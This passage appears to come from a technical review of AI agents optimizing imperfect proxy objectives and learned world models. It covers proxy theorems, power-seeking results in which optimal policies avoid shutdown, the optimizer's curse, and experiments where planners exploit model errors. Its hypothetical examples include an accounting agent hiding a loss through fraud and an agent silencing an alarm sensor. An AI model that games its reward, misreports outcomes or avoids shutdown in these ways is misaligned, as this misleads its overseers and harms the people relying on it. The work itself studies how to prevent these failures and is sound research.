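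The theorem also requires that what people want be independent of what turns out to be possible, and that the objective score only outcomes. It therefore does not cover an objective that scores actions directly, such as one that rewards an agent for imitating people, or a flat ban on editing the simulator. Marklund and colleagues think designers will use outcome-based objectives anyway, because these let someone reward a cure for cancer without knowing how to find one. They acknowledge that companies usually train a system for a limited time, then deploy it with its parameters frozen. Such a system is not explicitly maximizing anything when people use it, and the theorem does not establish whether it behaves as if it were.

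### Limited optimization

An agent can benefit from a poor proxy if it doesn't optimize too hard. Marklund and colleagues call this *Goldilocks' Law*. They start from the best uninformed policies, each equally likely, and let the agent shift probability towards the ones with higher proxy scores. The probability of a policy π becomes proportional to

P₀(π) · exp(λ f(π)),

where P₀(π) is its starting probability, f(π) is its expected proxy reward, and λ is the optimization pressure. With λ = 0, the agent ignores the proxy. As λ grows, it approaches the policy with the highest proxy score.

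One example starts with 1,000 policies. Of these, 500 have a proxy score of 1 and a true value of 0.7, 499 have a proxy score of 0 and a true value of 0.5, and one exploits a loophole, with a proxy score of 2 and a true value of 0.

| Optimization pressure λ | Probability of the loophole | Average true value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.60 |
| 3 | 3.7% | 0.67 |
| 5 | 23% | 0.54 |
| 10 | 98% | 0.02 |

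Moderate pressure beats no pressure, because it mostly moves probability from the mediocre policies to the good ones. Strong pressure finds the loophole.

The theorem holds for any limit on the number of bits, however small. As long as some of the starting policies may really be better than others, there is a proxy within that limit and a positive λ that together beat every uninformed policy. The proof uses a proxy that is a faint copy of the true reward with random noise added. With this proxy, the true value starts to rise as soon as λ rises from zero. The theorem proves only that a suitable λ exists, and gives designers no way to find it. A proxy with worse errors than random noise could lower the true value as soon as λ rises from zero.

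Marklund and colleagues discuss two ways companies already limit optimization. During reinforcement learning, which trains a model by reward, developers often penalize a language model for moving too far from the version that had only learned to predict text, and they may also stop training early. Marklund and colleagues interpret both as limits on how much the agent learns about its environment, and cite experiments by Pan and colleagues in support of limiting capabilities.

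That interpretation fits early stopping better than it fits the penalty. In the table, the agent can predict the loophole's effects exactly at every level of pressure, including zero. A policy that stays close to its starting point can reflect only a little information about the environment, but the system's world model may contain much more. A developer who relies on the penalty alone therefore has a system that can already predict what the loophole would do and will use it if someone loosens the penalty.

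### Objectives that leave something out

Marklund and colleagues assume that the designer sets the objective once, before the agent learns about its environment. An older model, from Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021), allows revisions and does not need random rewards. It describes the world by a list of attributes that people care about, all of which compete for limited resources. The robot's objective includes only some of them.

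If the robot's optimization converges, every attribute omitted from its objective ends up at its lowest possible value. If an omitted attribute were still above its minimum, the robot could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise an attribute in the objective, so the optimization would not have converged.

Their example is a website that recommends content. People care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and the true value is the sum of the four. Because attention is limited, the squares of the four numbers cannot add up to more than 100. The designers can measure revenue and engagement most easily, so they optimize only those. Suppose no attribute can fall below zero, and the site starts with 1 each for revenue and engagement and 7 each for diversity and well-being, a total of 16. As the program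 shifts resources evenly from diversity and well-being to revenue and engagement, the total first rises to 20, with all four attributes at 5. It then falls to 14.1, with revenue and engagement at about 7.1 each and the other two at zero. The proxy, which is the sum of revenue and engagement, rises throughout, from 2 to 14.1.

The size of the loss depends on how far an omitted attribute can fall. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that, for any chosen level, further optimization eventually pushes the true value below it if the omitted attribute has a low enough floor and if pushing the world far enough in any direction becomes either impossible or undesirable. Diminishing returns are a typical reason it becomes undesirable. In the website example, the floor at zero limits the loss.

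The model assumes that everything people value competes for the same resources, which is pessimistic because many things don't. A chess program whose objective omits the opponent's health has no use for the resources that keep the opponent healthy, at least while its model covers only the board. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell do not study how their results depend on what the robot knows.

They study two remedies. The first is for the robot to hold every omitted attribute constant, so that any gain in a suitably chosen proxy is a real gain. But the designer would have to protect a large set of things without listing them. The second is for people to revise the objective as they watch the results. In the worst case this is useless, because the robot might destroy a great deal of something valuable for a tiny gain in its score, so the only safe choice is to switch it off at once. But if the robot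 wastes nothing, changes the world slowly compared with how fast people react, and does not interfere with the revisions, people can keep directing it toward whatever matters most at the moment, and each step improves things.

An objective that includes every attribute can still fail if it gives them the wrong weights. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) study such objectives in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, where they report Neth's objection that omission is only one way to simplify human values. A restaurant's agent might correctly value both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction. If it gives too much weight to the number of meals, its highest-scoring plan may be to serve as many terrible meals as possible. Cross and colleagues prove that an objective of this kind can lead to any result where no attribute could improve without another getting worse.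 The damage can therefore be no worse than the worst of these results.

Their simplest example shows why high average accuracy gives so little protection when an optimizer picks whichever outcome scores highest. Two railway switches have four combined positions, one of which makes two trains collide. An agent could value the other three exactly as people do and still give the collision the top score. With 20 switches there are 1,048,576 combined positions, and an agent could be right about all but one of them and still choose the crash.

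Cross and colleagues prove that such objectives exist, but they don't show that training is likely to produce them. They expect the most natural objectives to be well aligned if the designers' test is strict. Estimating the danger would require knowing which wrong objectives training tends to produce, and their model contains no assumption about that.

### Why many objectives favour keeping options open

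Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, handle an unknown objective differently. They fix the environment and ask what the best policy does under most possible reward functions. Their agent moves between a finite number of states, receives a reward that depends on the state, and has an exact model of how its actions change the state.

Suppose an agent reaches a fork. Turning left switches it off for good, while turning right leads to a room with three exits, each leading to a different state where it can stay forever. Only the long-run average reward counts. Four different rewards can be assigned to the four final states in 24 ways. The off state gets the highest reward in six of them, so turning right is optimal in the other 18.

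The general proof swaps rewards between states. If a reward function makes turning left better, exchanging the reward of the off state with that of a state on the right makes turning right better. Each reward function that favours left can therefore be paired with one that favours right, and where the right side has more options, some that favour right remain unpaired. Turner and colleagues apply this to the video game Pac-Man. Being caught by a ghost leads to a single "game over" state, while staying alive leaves thousands of possibilities, so most reward functions favour staying alive even if they are unrelated to the game's usual score.

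"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" defines the *power* of a state as the average future reward an optimal agent could get from it, taken over many reward functions. If rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, the off state has a power of 1/2, the average of one random number. A state from which the agent can stay put or move to one other state and stay there has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two random numbers.

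These results concern optimal policies in small, fully observable worlds. Turner and colleagues expect the main conclusions to generalize, but they point out that learned policies are rarely optimal, even when they are superhuman. Turner's later thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), extends the theory to learned policies.

A bigger problem is that "most" refers to a count of the ways to shuffle rewards among states, and designers do not choose objectives by shuffling. Thorstad objects that an agent maximizes the values it has, so the count is little help in predicting its behaviour unless training could easily have produced the shuffled versions of those values. The step from avoiding shutdown to taking resources from people is also only a conjecture in Turner and colleagues' paper.

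*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) keeps the idea of random goals but drops the assumption that rewards add up over time. It measures an agent's power by the set of "lotteries" the agent can choose from, where a lottery gives a probability to each final outcome. If one situation offers every lottery that another does, plus others, an agent with random goals is more likely to choose it. If the larger set extends beyond the smaller one in every direction, the agent is practically certain to choose it.

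Good's theorem fits this framework. Free information never shrinks the set, because the agent can do the same thing whatever it learns. So an agent that knows little would tend to seek a better world model for almost any goal, good or bad. Real information usually takes resources to get, though, and Tarsney treats free information as an idealization.

Most real choices open some possibilities and close others, and in those cases power may not predict what an agent will choose. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of situations by power can predict the choices of agents with unknown goals. Suppose an agent faces ten possible outcomes and has two options. The first lets it rule out any one outcome, leaving the other nine equally likely. The second lets it raise the probability of any one outcome to 25%, with the other nine equally likely. An agent that likes every outcome but one prefers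 the first option, which guarantees an outcome it likes, while the second gives it only a 92% chance. An agent that likes only one outcome prefers the second option, which gives it a 25% chance instead of 11%. We therefore can't tell which option gives more power without knowing what the agent wants.

One agent can also have power without reducing another's. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza, each willing to go along with anyone else's suggestion, so that each has absolute power over the toppings. Conflict begins when agents want different things and will not give way.

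The prediction that an agent will seek power becomes much stronger when the agent has a good chance of near-absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome almost for certain. That power would help with nearly every goal, so the agent might sacrifice a lot or take large risks to get it. Tarsney thinks the theorems may be relatively uninformative about what agents will do in a world with many strong competitors, where seeking power is risky and rules out other good things.

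## What theorems show when the model itself is wrong

Good's theorem and the results on proxy objectives assume that the agent's predictions are right. A planner that learns its world model from data will get some predictions wrong. When it picks the plan with the highest predicted score, that score tends to be too high.

### The optimizer's curse

Suppose a delivery van's planner compares three routes that each take 60 minutes. Its predictions are right on average but contain random errors with a standard deviation of 10 minutes. Because the planner picks the route with the lowest predicted time, it will underestimate that route's time by about 8.5 minutes on average. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) shows that selection alone causes this underestimate, even if no individual estimate is biased. With 30 equally good routes, the underestimate would be about 20 minutes, according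 to a textbook passage quoted in *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*.

The gap is smaller when the routes' true travel times differ. Suppose they are 60, 70 and 80 minutes. Figures from Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction to their paper imply that the planner picks the fastest route 73% of the time, and that its chosen route takes 5.4 minutes longer than predicted on average. With errors a third as large, it would pick the fastest route 98% of the time, and its chosen route would take about a quarter of a minute longer than predicted on average.

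*Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling* (2026) gives an upper limit for this effect. If K options have random errors of scale s, the expected overrating of the winner is at most s·√(2 ln K). For the van, that is 26 minutes with 30 routes and 53 minutes with a million. Considering about 33,000 times as many plans only doubles the limit, and halving the errors offsets the increase. A better model that adds many candidate plans can therefore reduce the planner's exposure to the curse if its predictions also become more accurate.

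Smith and Winkler recommend combining each estimate with prior knowledge. If routes in the area average 60 minutes with a standard deviation of 10, and the model's errors are just as large, a prediction of 40 minutes should be adjusted to 50. When all the estimates are equally uncertain, this lowers expectations for the top-ranked option without changing the ranking, but it can change the ranking when some estimates are less certain than others. One commenter on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* imagines ten boxes of gold coins, each labelled with an estimate of how many it holds. One box has a very precise estimate of 50. The other nine have rough estimates, the highest of which is 60, but each actually holds 45 coins.

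Applying the remedy requires knowing roughly how large the errors are and which plans they affect, and the usual checks of a model's accuracy may not reveal this. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) simulates a program that assigns refugees to cities to improve their chances of finding work. By design, no assignment in the simulation could beat a random one. The standard method, which uses a predictive model to choose the assignments and then to estimate their benefit, still reported gains of around 60%.

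Errors of this kind can survive even if the model is accurate on held-out data, stable and well calibrated. Those checks measure accuracy on past decisions, whereas the optimizer favours decisions that may have been rare in the past. Judging the choices with a second model trained on separate data doesn't reliably help either, because both models can have the same bias. Where past decisions were assigned at random, Bastani and colleagues recommend a check that needs no predictive model. It uses only the cases where the actual decision matched the recommended one, and weights each case by the inverse of the probability of that decision being assigned.

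### Planning too far ahead with too little data

*The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues, 2015) connects the overrating of plans to the planning horizon. The paper's planner multiplies a reward t steps ahead by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is below 1. Its effective horizon is 1/(1 − γ), so a γ of 0.9 means about ten steps and 0.99 about a hundred.

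They fix the states, actions and rewards but leave open how actions change the state. Then they count the policies that would be optimal in at least one possible world. If γ is zero and there are no ties, the only such policy is to take the highest immediate reward. Raising γ never removes a policy from the set. Once γ is high enough, the set contains at least A^(S−2) of the A^S possible policies, where A is the number of actions and S the number of states. With two actions and ten states, that is at least 256 out of 1,024.

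At a long enough horizon, nearly every policy is optimal in some possible world. One can describe a world in which the policy's actions lead to the best state and all others lead to a worse one, and over time that difference outweighs any immediate reward. The planner therefore needs data to rule out many more policies than it would at a short horizon, and with little data some of them will look best by luck. This is the planning version of *overfitting*, in which a learner with too many possible explanations picks one that fits the noise in its data.

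Write L for the horizon that really matters, H for the horizon the planner uses, R for the largest possible reward per step and n for the number of times the planner has observed each action in each state. N is the number of policies that could be optimal at horizon H. With probability at least 1 − p, the planner's loss compared with the best policy is at most

R(L − H) + 2RH² · √( ln(2SAN/p) / 2n ).

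The first term is the loss from ignoring later rewards, which shrinks as H grows. The second is the loss from planning with a wrong model, which grows with H but shrinks with more data. The bound is usually lowest at some intermediate horizon, which gets longer as the data improve.

Jiang and colleagues tested this on 1,000 randomly generated problems with ten states, two actions and a true horizon of 100 steps. The planner learned each model from five to fifty records of random behaviour, each ten steps long. On average, the best discount factor corresponded to a horizon of two or three steps, and it rose with the amount of data. They found the same pattern in tree search with a correct model but a limited number of simulated futures, where the best search depth was intermediate and increased as the number of simulations rose from 5,000 to 100,000. A planner with a correct model can therefore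 still overfit if it simulates too few futures.

Recent world models show a similar peak. In *ProWorld* (2026), the success rate was 66% with a three-step horizon, 78% with five steps and 60% with twenty. *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (2026) found that predictions reliably ranked an expert's actions above random ones only for targets about five to ten control steps away.

Long-range planning may fail because of a poor objective as well as inaccurate predictions. In *The Objective Is the Bottleneck* (2026), success fell from 94% to 26% when the goal moved from 25 to 100 steps away. With a different planning objective, success was 98% at both distances. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026) reports that, of three models, the one with the most accurate one-step predictions was the worst at long-range planning on one task. But *The Objective Is the Bottleneck*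 found that the most accurate predictor became the best long-range planner with a sound objective.

### Policies that change places

Beyond how far the winner falls short of its predicted score, which is the optimizer's curse, a more basic question is whether the model ranks policies correctly. A world model is exploitable, in the sense defined earlier, if it ranks some pair of policies in the opposite order from their real values. Bhamidipaty and colleagues, in *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable*, prove that this is almost unavoidable when the planner can freely adjust the probability of each action. A wrong model is then exploitable unless it ranks all policies in their true order, or all policies have the same value in the model or in reality.

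For example, the van's planner chooses how often to cross a bridge in the morning and in the evening. Crossing saves 6 minutes in the morning and 2 in the evening, but the model predicts 5 and 3.

| Policy | Real average saving | Predicted average saving |
|---|---|---|
| Cross every morning and on 80% of evenings | 7.6 minutes | 7.4 minutes |
| Cross on 90% of mornings and every evening | 7.4 minutes | 7.5 minutes |

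The model ranks these two policies in the wrong order. But crossing every time is the best policy both in reality and in the model, so a planner that finds the model's best policy will still choose the policy that is best in reality.

The general proof starts from a single policy and considers small changes to its action probabilities. If the change that improves the real result fastest points in a different direction from the one that improves the predicted result fastest, some change improves the real result while lowering the predicted one. A small step in that direction gives an exploitable pair. If the two fastest directions match everywhere in even a small region of policies, the mathematical form of the total reward implies that the real and predicted results rank all policies the same way. Restricting the planner to policies close to the best therefore doesn't help, as the van example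 illustrates.

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) had already proved the corresponding result for two reward functions in the same world, in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. In one example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, all equally valuable, but the proxy counts only the attic and the bedroom. If the robot must either clean a room or skip it, the proxy never ranks a worse result above a better one. If the robot can also clean a room with some probability, the proxy can rank a worse result higher. Cleaning just the attic scores 1 on the proxy and has a true value of 1. Cleaning the kitchen for certain and the attic with 90% probability scores only 0.9 but has a true value of 1.9.

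Bhamidipaty and colleagues derive both results from one theorem about reversed rankings. They also show that every case of model exploitation has a matching case of reward hacking, in which the world model is correct but a different reward function reverses the ranking of the same two policies. However, some cases of reward hacking have no matching case of model exploitation. For example, if the reward depends only on the action and each policy repeats one action forever, a wrong reward function can reverse the policies' ranking, but no error about consequences can.

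The two problems also differ when the planner has only a finite list of policies. Skalse and colleagues' work, with a small correction from Bhamidipaty and colleagues, guarantees that some proxy differs from the true reward without reversing the ranking of any two policies. No such guarantee exists for world models, but the counterexample is harmless because it has three policies that every possible world model ranks correctly.

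Some pairs of policies that the proxy ranks in the wrong order matter little in practice. Skalse and colleagues point out that a policy with a low proxy score and a high true value may be too complex for the search ever to find, such as one that would let a robot learning to wash dishes solve climate change.

### The safe horizon

Because small reversals may not matter, Bhamidipaty and colleagues also ask how far ahead a planner can look before large ones become possible. They count a reversal as large when one policy is actually better by more than a chosen tolerance ε, but the model predicts that the other is better by more than ε. The model's error δ is the largest share of probability it assigns to the wrong next states, across all states and actions.

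*An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) shows how a model's errors build up. If the model's error at each step is at most δ, then after t steps the model and reality still agree on at least (1 − δ)ᵗ of the probability. With an error of 0.01, that is about 90% after ten steps and 37% after a hundred. The older version of the lemma kept adding the same error at each step, even after the model could not get any more wrong. With the same 0.01 error, rewards between 0 and 1, and a horizon of 1,000 steps, it allowed an error of 9,990 in a total that cannot exceed 1,000. Lobel and Parr reduce this to 909, the true worst case.

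For rewards between 0 and 1 per step, no reversal can exceed the tolerance as long as the effective horizon is at most

H = [ (1 + ε) + √( (1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ ) ] / 2.

With a tolerance of 1, this simplifies to 1 + 1/√δ. An error of 0.01 allows a horizon of 11 steps, and an error of 0.0001 allows 101.

A simple example shows that the limit can't be longer in general. A machine earns 1 for every hour it runs. One of its settings is safe, and the other has a 1% chance each hour of breaking it for good. The model swaps the two settings, so the planner picks the dangerous one. At a horizon of 11 hours, the safe setting is worth 11 and the dangerous one 10, so the mistake loses 1. At a horizon of 101 hours, it loses 50.5. If the chance of breaking is only 0.01% an hour, the loss at 101 hours is 1 again.

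The horizon grows so slowly because the tolerance stays at 1 while the largest possible total reward increases. If a designer instead tolerates reversals of up to a tenth of that total, the same formula allows about 12 steps with an error of 0.01 and 1,112 with an error of 0.0001.

The guarantee covers the worst case, so it can be far too cautious. Bhamidipaty and colleagues give two examples with three states and a horizon of ten steps. In one, a model with an error of 0.81 produces reversals of at most 0.66, although the theorem allows 8.79. In the other, a model with a smaller error of 0.64 produces a reversal of 4.35. Which predictions are wrong can therefore matter more than the size of the error. Because δ is the largest error anywhere, a model that completely mispredicts one action and is otherwise perfect has a δ of 1. At a tolerance of 1, its safe horizon is two steps, even if no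 sensible policy would take that action.

The theorems also require a finite number of states and actions, and an agent that can see the whole state. Bhamidipaty and colleagues leave continuous and partly hidden worlds to future work, so the formula doesn't directly give a safe horizon for a robot that plans from camera images. They think small, rare reversals are unlikely to be a meaningful safety concern in practice.

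### Accuracy and long plans

A more accurate model rules out plans that only seemed to work, and it lets a planner rely on longer plans that do work. Suppose an accounting agent, scored on reported profit, considers hiding a loss through a chain of twenty transactions. If its model has an independent 90% chance of predicting each transaction correctly, all twenty predictions will be right only 12% of the time. At 99% accuracy per transaction this rises to 82%, and at 99.9% to 98%. The same improvement would help an honest twenty-step plan just as much.

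The safe horizon does not protect against this fraud, because the theorem takes the reward as given and compares only the predictions. As the model's error approaches zero, the safe horizon grows without limit, and the remaining danger comes from the objective. A developer could still keep the agent's horizon short, which would rule out many long frauds along with many useful plans. But Jiang and colleagues justify a short horizon by the poor quality of the data, and that justification weakens as the model improves.

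## Experiments in which planners exploit errors in learned models

*World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018) gave an early demonstration of model exploitation, using the video game Doom. The agent had to survive in a room where monsters on the far side shoot fireballs at it. Its score was the number of time steps it stayed alive, up to 2,100 (about a minute). The agent trained entirely inside a learned model of the game and played the real game only afterwards.

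Ha and Schmidhuber built the imitation from 10,000 recorded games of random play. One network compressed each video frame into 64 numbers. A second network learned to use those numbers and the player's action to predict the next frame's numbers and whether the player would die. The second network could run a whole game, which they called a dream, by working from its own predictions. An evolutionary search then adjusted the 1,088 parameters of a small controller to make it survive as long as possible in the dream.

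In early runs, the search found a controller whose movements could stop the imagined monsters from firing, sometimes by keeping fireballs from appearing and sometimes by making them vanish as they formed. No movement does this in the real game. The world model had learned only from random play, so its predictions were unreliable in situations that such play seldom produced. The controller also received the second network's internal state as an input, which Ha and Schmidhuber compare to seeing the game engine's memory as well as the screen. This made it easier for the search to find movements that disrupted the predictions.

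Their remedy was to make the dream less predictable. The second network gives probabilities for a range of possible next frames, and the dream continues with a frame sampled from that range. A setting called the *temperature* controls how random the sampling is. At a low temperature, the dream nearly always continues with the most likely frame. At a high temperature, fireballs move more erratically and the agent sometimes dies for no visible reason. Ha and Schmidhuber trained controllers at five temperatures and tested them in the real game.

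| Temperature | Average score in the dream | Average score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

The controller trained at the lowest temperature survived for nearly the full minute in the learned model but for only five or six seconds in the real game. That was no better than random play, which scores 210 in the real game.

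The controller that extinguished fireballs is a clearer example of a search finding an error than that row of the table, because its score depended on particular movements. In that row, at a temperature of 0.10, the imagined monsters never fired, whatever the controller did. Almost any controller would have earned a perfect score, so the search did not select for the ability to dodge.

Randomness helps because a trick that relies on an exact series of wrong predictions tends to fail when the predictions vary. Too much randomness makes the dream too hard to learn from. Ha and Schmidhuber needed the real game to find the best temperature, because the dream scores were highest where the real scores were lowest.

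### Ensembles and short predictions

Simulated robots had the same problem. *Model-Ensemble Trust-Region Policy Optimization* (Kurutach, Clavera and colleagues, 2018) studied the usual training loop, in which an agent collects data with its current policy, trains a world model on the data, and improves the policy inside the model. The policy often moved towards situations where the model had little data, and then failed badly outside the model. As in the refugee simulation, testing the model on held-out data doesn't prevent this.

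Kurutach and colleagues replaced the single model with an *ensemble*, several networks trained on the same data but with different random starting weights and with the data in a different order. For each imagined step, the program picks one network at random to make the prediction. Suppose one network out of five wrongly predicts that a robot can walk through a wall, and crossing the wall takes three steps. The robot then gets through in only one of 125 imagined attempts, because the program has to pick the faulty network three times in a row.

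The ensemble also determines when to stop improving the policy. After every five updates, the program checks the share of networks in which the policy still does better than before. If that share falls below 70%, the program soon stops updating the policy and collects new data. Kurutach and colleagues report that the method performed as well as the best methods without a world model while using a hundredth of the data. The method does not protect against errors that all the networks share.

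Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019) also used an ensemble in *When to Trust Your Model*, but they limited how far it had to predict. Their program starts from a situation the agent has really been in, predicts a few steps ahead rather than a whole episode, and repeats this from many other real situations. The policy learns from these short sequences, in which errors have little time to build up.

They tested different sequence lengths on a simulated one-legged robot that learns to hop, in episodes of 1,000 steps. The best results came from starting with one-step predictions and gradually lengthening them to 15 steps. One-step predictions alone gave much of the benefit. The model was accurate enough for 200-step predictions, but the policy learned less well from them. Predictions of 500 steps were too inaccurate to be useful.

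To check for exploitation, Janner and colleagues compared the trained policy's scores inside and outside the model. On the hopping task, the two were highly correlated. Across their tasks, the model tended to predict lower scores than the policy earned outside it, whereas exploitation would make the predictions too high. They conclude that a policy may not exploit the model at all if the imagined sequences are short enough, though the ensemble probably helped too.

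Even with short predicted sequences, the policy can learn actions that bring reward hundreds of steps later, because a separate network learns to estimate the long-run reward from each situation. This method limits only how far the world model predicts at a time, while the safe horizon in the theorems limits how far ahead the planner considers results. The method therefore wouldn't stop an accounting agent from learning a long fraud that works.

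The method is still in use. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, reports that training often uses five to twenty imagined steps for each real one, with the real steps serving as a check on the model's errors. *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* (2024) refines the method by estimating where the model is reliable and adapting the imagined sequences accordingly.

*Dream-MPC* found little difference between predicted and actual scores on the pendulum task, but that check also used short predictions, of 15 steps. The version of the planner it tested had no safeguard based on uncertainty, but it searched very little. For each action, it took five candidate sequences based on a trained policy and adjusted each once, which required 75 predictions from the world model. A rival planner that used the cross-entropy method required 120,000. A planner that tries so few plans has little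 chance of finding the model's errors, so the limited search may explain the result as well as the short horizon does.

### Penalties for uncertainty

Sometimes an agent has to learn from a fixed set of records, for instance because experiments would be dangerous. Its designers then can't correct the model by trying out the policy. Two methods from 2020 instead discourage the planner from relying on predictions that may be wrong.

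*MOPO* (2020) reduces the reward for every imagined step by an amount that depends on the model's uncertainty. The planner maximizes

r(s,a) − λ·u(s,a),

where r(s,a) is the reward for action a in situation s, u(s,a) is an estimate of the model's error there, and λ sets how cautious the planner should be. *MOReL* (2020) uses a cut-off. If the predictions of an ensemble differ by more than a threshold, the method treats the action as unknown, as *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* explains. Any plan that includes an unknown action goes to an imaginary state called HALT, which carries a large penalty and has no exit.

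Such a penalty removes good plans along with bad ones. When *Dream-MPC* added an uncertainty penalty to the existing planner TD-MPC2, the planner's average score on eight tasks with a simulated humanoid fell from 761 to 166, mostly because of one reaching task. On eight other control tasks, the average barely changed, from 657 to 652. This penalty was based on disagreement between estimates of future reward, so the result doesn't apply directly to MOPO. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) has since used MOPO's penalty successfully on real robots.

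The protection also disappears as the model improves. Suppose the water plant's agent has seen few service records. It predicts zero alarms if it recalibrates the sensor, with an uncertainty of five, and one alarm if it cleans the intake, with an uncertainty of 0.5. With λ = 1, recalibrating counts as 5 alarms and cleaning as 1.5, so the agent cleans the intake. After it learns from more records, both uncertainties fall to 0.2. Recalibrating now counts as 0.2 alarms and cleaning as 1.2, so the agent recalibrates the sensor, which silences it.

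The penalty had prevented a harmful plan only because the agent's model was still uncertain whether the plan would work. The theorem in MOPO implies that this limitation is general. It guarantees a policy about as good as any policy that stays where the model is reliable. When the model is perfect and the uncertainty is zero, the method recovers the optimal policy for the stated reward, even if that reward is a bad proxy.

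### Imagined grasps and retraining

Model exploitation persists in recent robotics. Sommer and Schilling (2026), in *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models*, trained a small network to improve plans. It starts with a plan to do nothing and revises it eight times, using the predicted result and information about how changes to each action would affect that result. The network learned only by planning inside a fixed world model, so any systematic error in the model could become part of how it plans.

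In one task, a simulated arm had to pick up a cube and move it to a goal. Sommer and Schilling found that in some failures, the world model predicted a successful grasp when the gripper had missed, with the cube attaching itself to the arm "magically". A better search could not have fixed this, because the predicted grasp was a good plan according to the model.

They therefore corrected the model by retraining it on what the planner had actually done:

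1. They ran the trained planner for 3,600 episodes and recorded what happened, including its failures.
2. They mixed these records in equal parts with the original expert demonstrations and trained the world model further on the mixture.
3. They trained the planner again inside the corrected model.

They tried this on two world models, LeWorldModel and PLDM. An arm that did nothing passed the success test in 56% of trials, so they also calculated what share of the remaining 44 percentage points the planner gained. In the first row of the table, for example, the planner's success rate is 92.7%, so its share is (92.7 − 56)/44, or 83.4%.

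| World model | Success before | Success after | Adjusted success before | Adjusted success after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeWorldModel | 92.7% | 95.0% | 83.4% | 88.6% |
| PLDM | 85.3% | 93.3% | 66.6% | 84.8% |

Retraining removed nearly a third of the failures with LeWorldModel and more than half with PLDM. Imagined grasps also became much less common with LeWorldModel. Some of the improvement may have come simply from having more data, since the new episodes covered much more than missed grasps. A second round of retraining helped PLDM but not LeWorldModel, whose score on a separate set of tests went from 93.00% to 92.75%. Sommer and Schilling describe when exploitation will recur as an open question.

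*Back on Track* (Crosby, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports imagined grasps in a different system. An existing robot policy stayed in control while a monitor estimated whether it was making progress. When progress stalled, a planner used a small world model to search for a short correction, then returned control to the policy. In 3,000 simulated trials of ten kitchen tasks, the success rate rose from 72.6% to 81.5%. With the planner, the robot completed 369 trials that the policy alone would have failed, and failed 102 that the policy alone would have completed.

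These counts are unusually reliable because each trial ran twice from the same starting point with the same random numbers, so the two runs were identical until the planner intervened. On a real robot arm opening a lunchbox, the success rate rose from 40% in 120 trials to 60% in 50 trials.

The only task that got worse was putting a wine bottle on top of a cabinet, where success fell from 80.3% to 79.3%. The world model predicted grasps of the thin bottle that did not happen, and the robot sometimes knocked the bottle over. Success at putting the same bottle on a rack rose by 20.7 percentage points, because the policy's failures there were easier to recover from. An error in a model can therefore affect one task much more than another.

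This planner looked only ten steps ahead, so a short horizon does not rule out exploitation. A planner can exploit a single wrong prediction about whether the gripper has closed on a bottle. Horizons are hard to compare between systems because their steps differ in length, but contact between objects may be harder to predict than the swing of a pendulum.

Crosby and colleagues had already restricted the search to reduce exploitation. Their planner starts from the policy's proposed actions and varies them only in ways that are common in recorded robot movements. This left 13 directions in which to vary a plan instead of 60. When they used generic smooth variations instead, average success on four tasks fell from 80.9% to 76.2%. They say the restriction reduces exploitation but doesn't eliminate it. The restriction also keeps the planner from considering unusual plans that would work.

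### Correcting the model without new trials

Retraining on failures requires letting them happen first. *RENEW* tests a way to repair a world model using judgments about imagined events instead. An annotator sees two imagined results of an action and picks the more realistic one. The question has to be about realism because an annotator asked which result is better for the task might pick one where a robot reaches the exit of a maze by walking through a wall.

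Suppose the model assigns a probability of 0.6 to passing through a wall and 0.2 to stopping in front of it. The training formula converts this into a 25% chance that the annotator will choose stopping, since 0.2/(0.2 + 0.6) = 0.25. If the annotator chooses stopping, training adjusts the model to raise that figure. RENEW asks the annotator mostly about situations where the predictions of an ensemble of models differ, to avoid wasting questions on what the model has already learned.

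With 1,600 such judgments, RENEW raised the share of correct predictions from 83.8% to 96.5% in 5-by-5 mazes and from 87.9% to 94.9% in 20-by-20 mazes. Asking about randomly chosen situations instead raised it to 89.7% and 93.2%, respectively. In Sokoban, a puzzle game about pushing boxes, random questions made the model worse, while RENEW's questions improved it.

These results are preliminary. The annotator was a program that knew the right answers, whereas people would make mistakes. Training a model from scratch this way took about a million judgments to match one trained on a thousand recorded transitions. The experiment measured the model's accuracy and uncertainty but did not test whether a planner exploited the repaired model less. In the largest mazes, about one prediction in twenty was still wrong, and a single false gap in a wall that blocks a shortcut is enough for a planner to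 exploit.

### What happens as models improve

Improving a learned model's average accuracy doesn't guarantee that a planner will exploit its errors less. Suppose a robot arm can use a careful grasp that works 90% of the time, which its model predicts correctly, or a quick grasp that always misses. If the model gives the quick grasp a 95% chance of success, the planner chooses it. If further training lowers that prediction to 85%, the planner switches to the careful grasp, though 85% is still badly wrong. But if the training improves a thousand other predictions and leaves this one at 95%, the planner still chooses the quick grasp.

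The experiments do give some reason to expect exploitation to fall. Janner and colleagues found that when their model had learned from more data, its error grew more slowly as the policy moved away from the one that had collected the data. More data therefore improved the model not only in familiar situations but also in nearby unfamiliar ones, where a planner would otherwise find errors to exploit. Retraining the model on the planner's own behaviour targets those unfamiliar situations directly, and the results with the cube suggest that it works.

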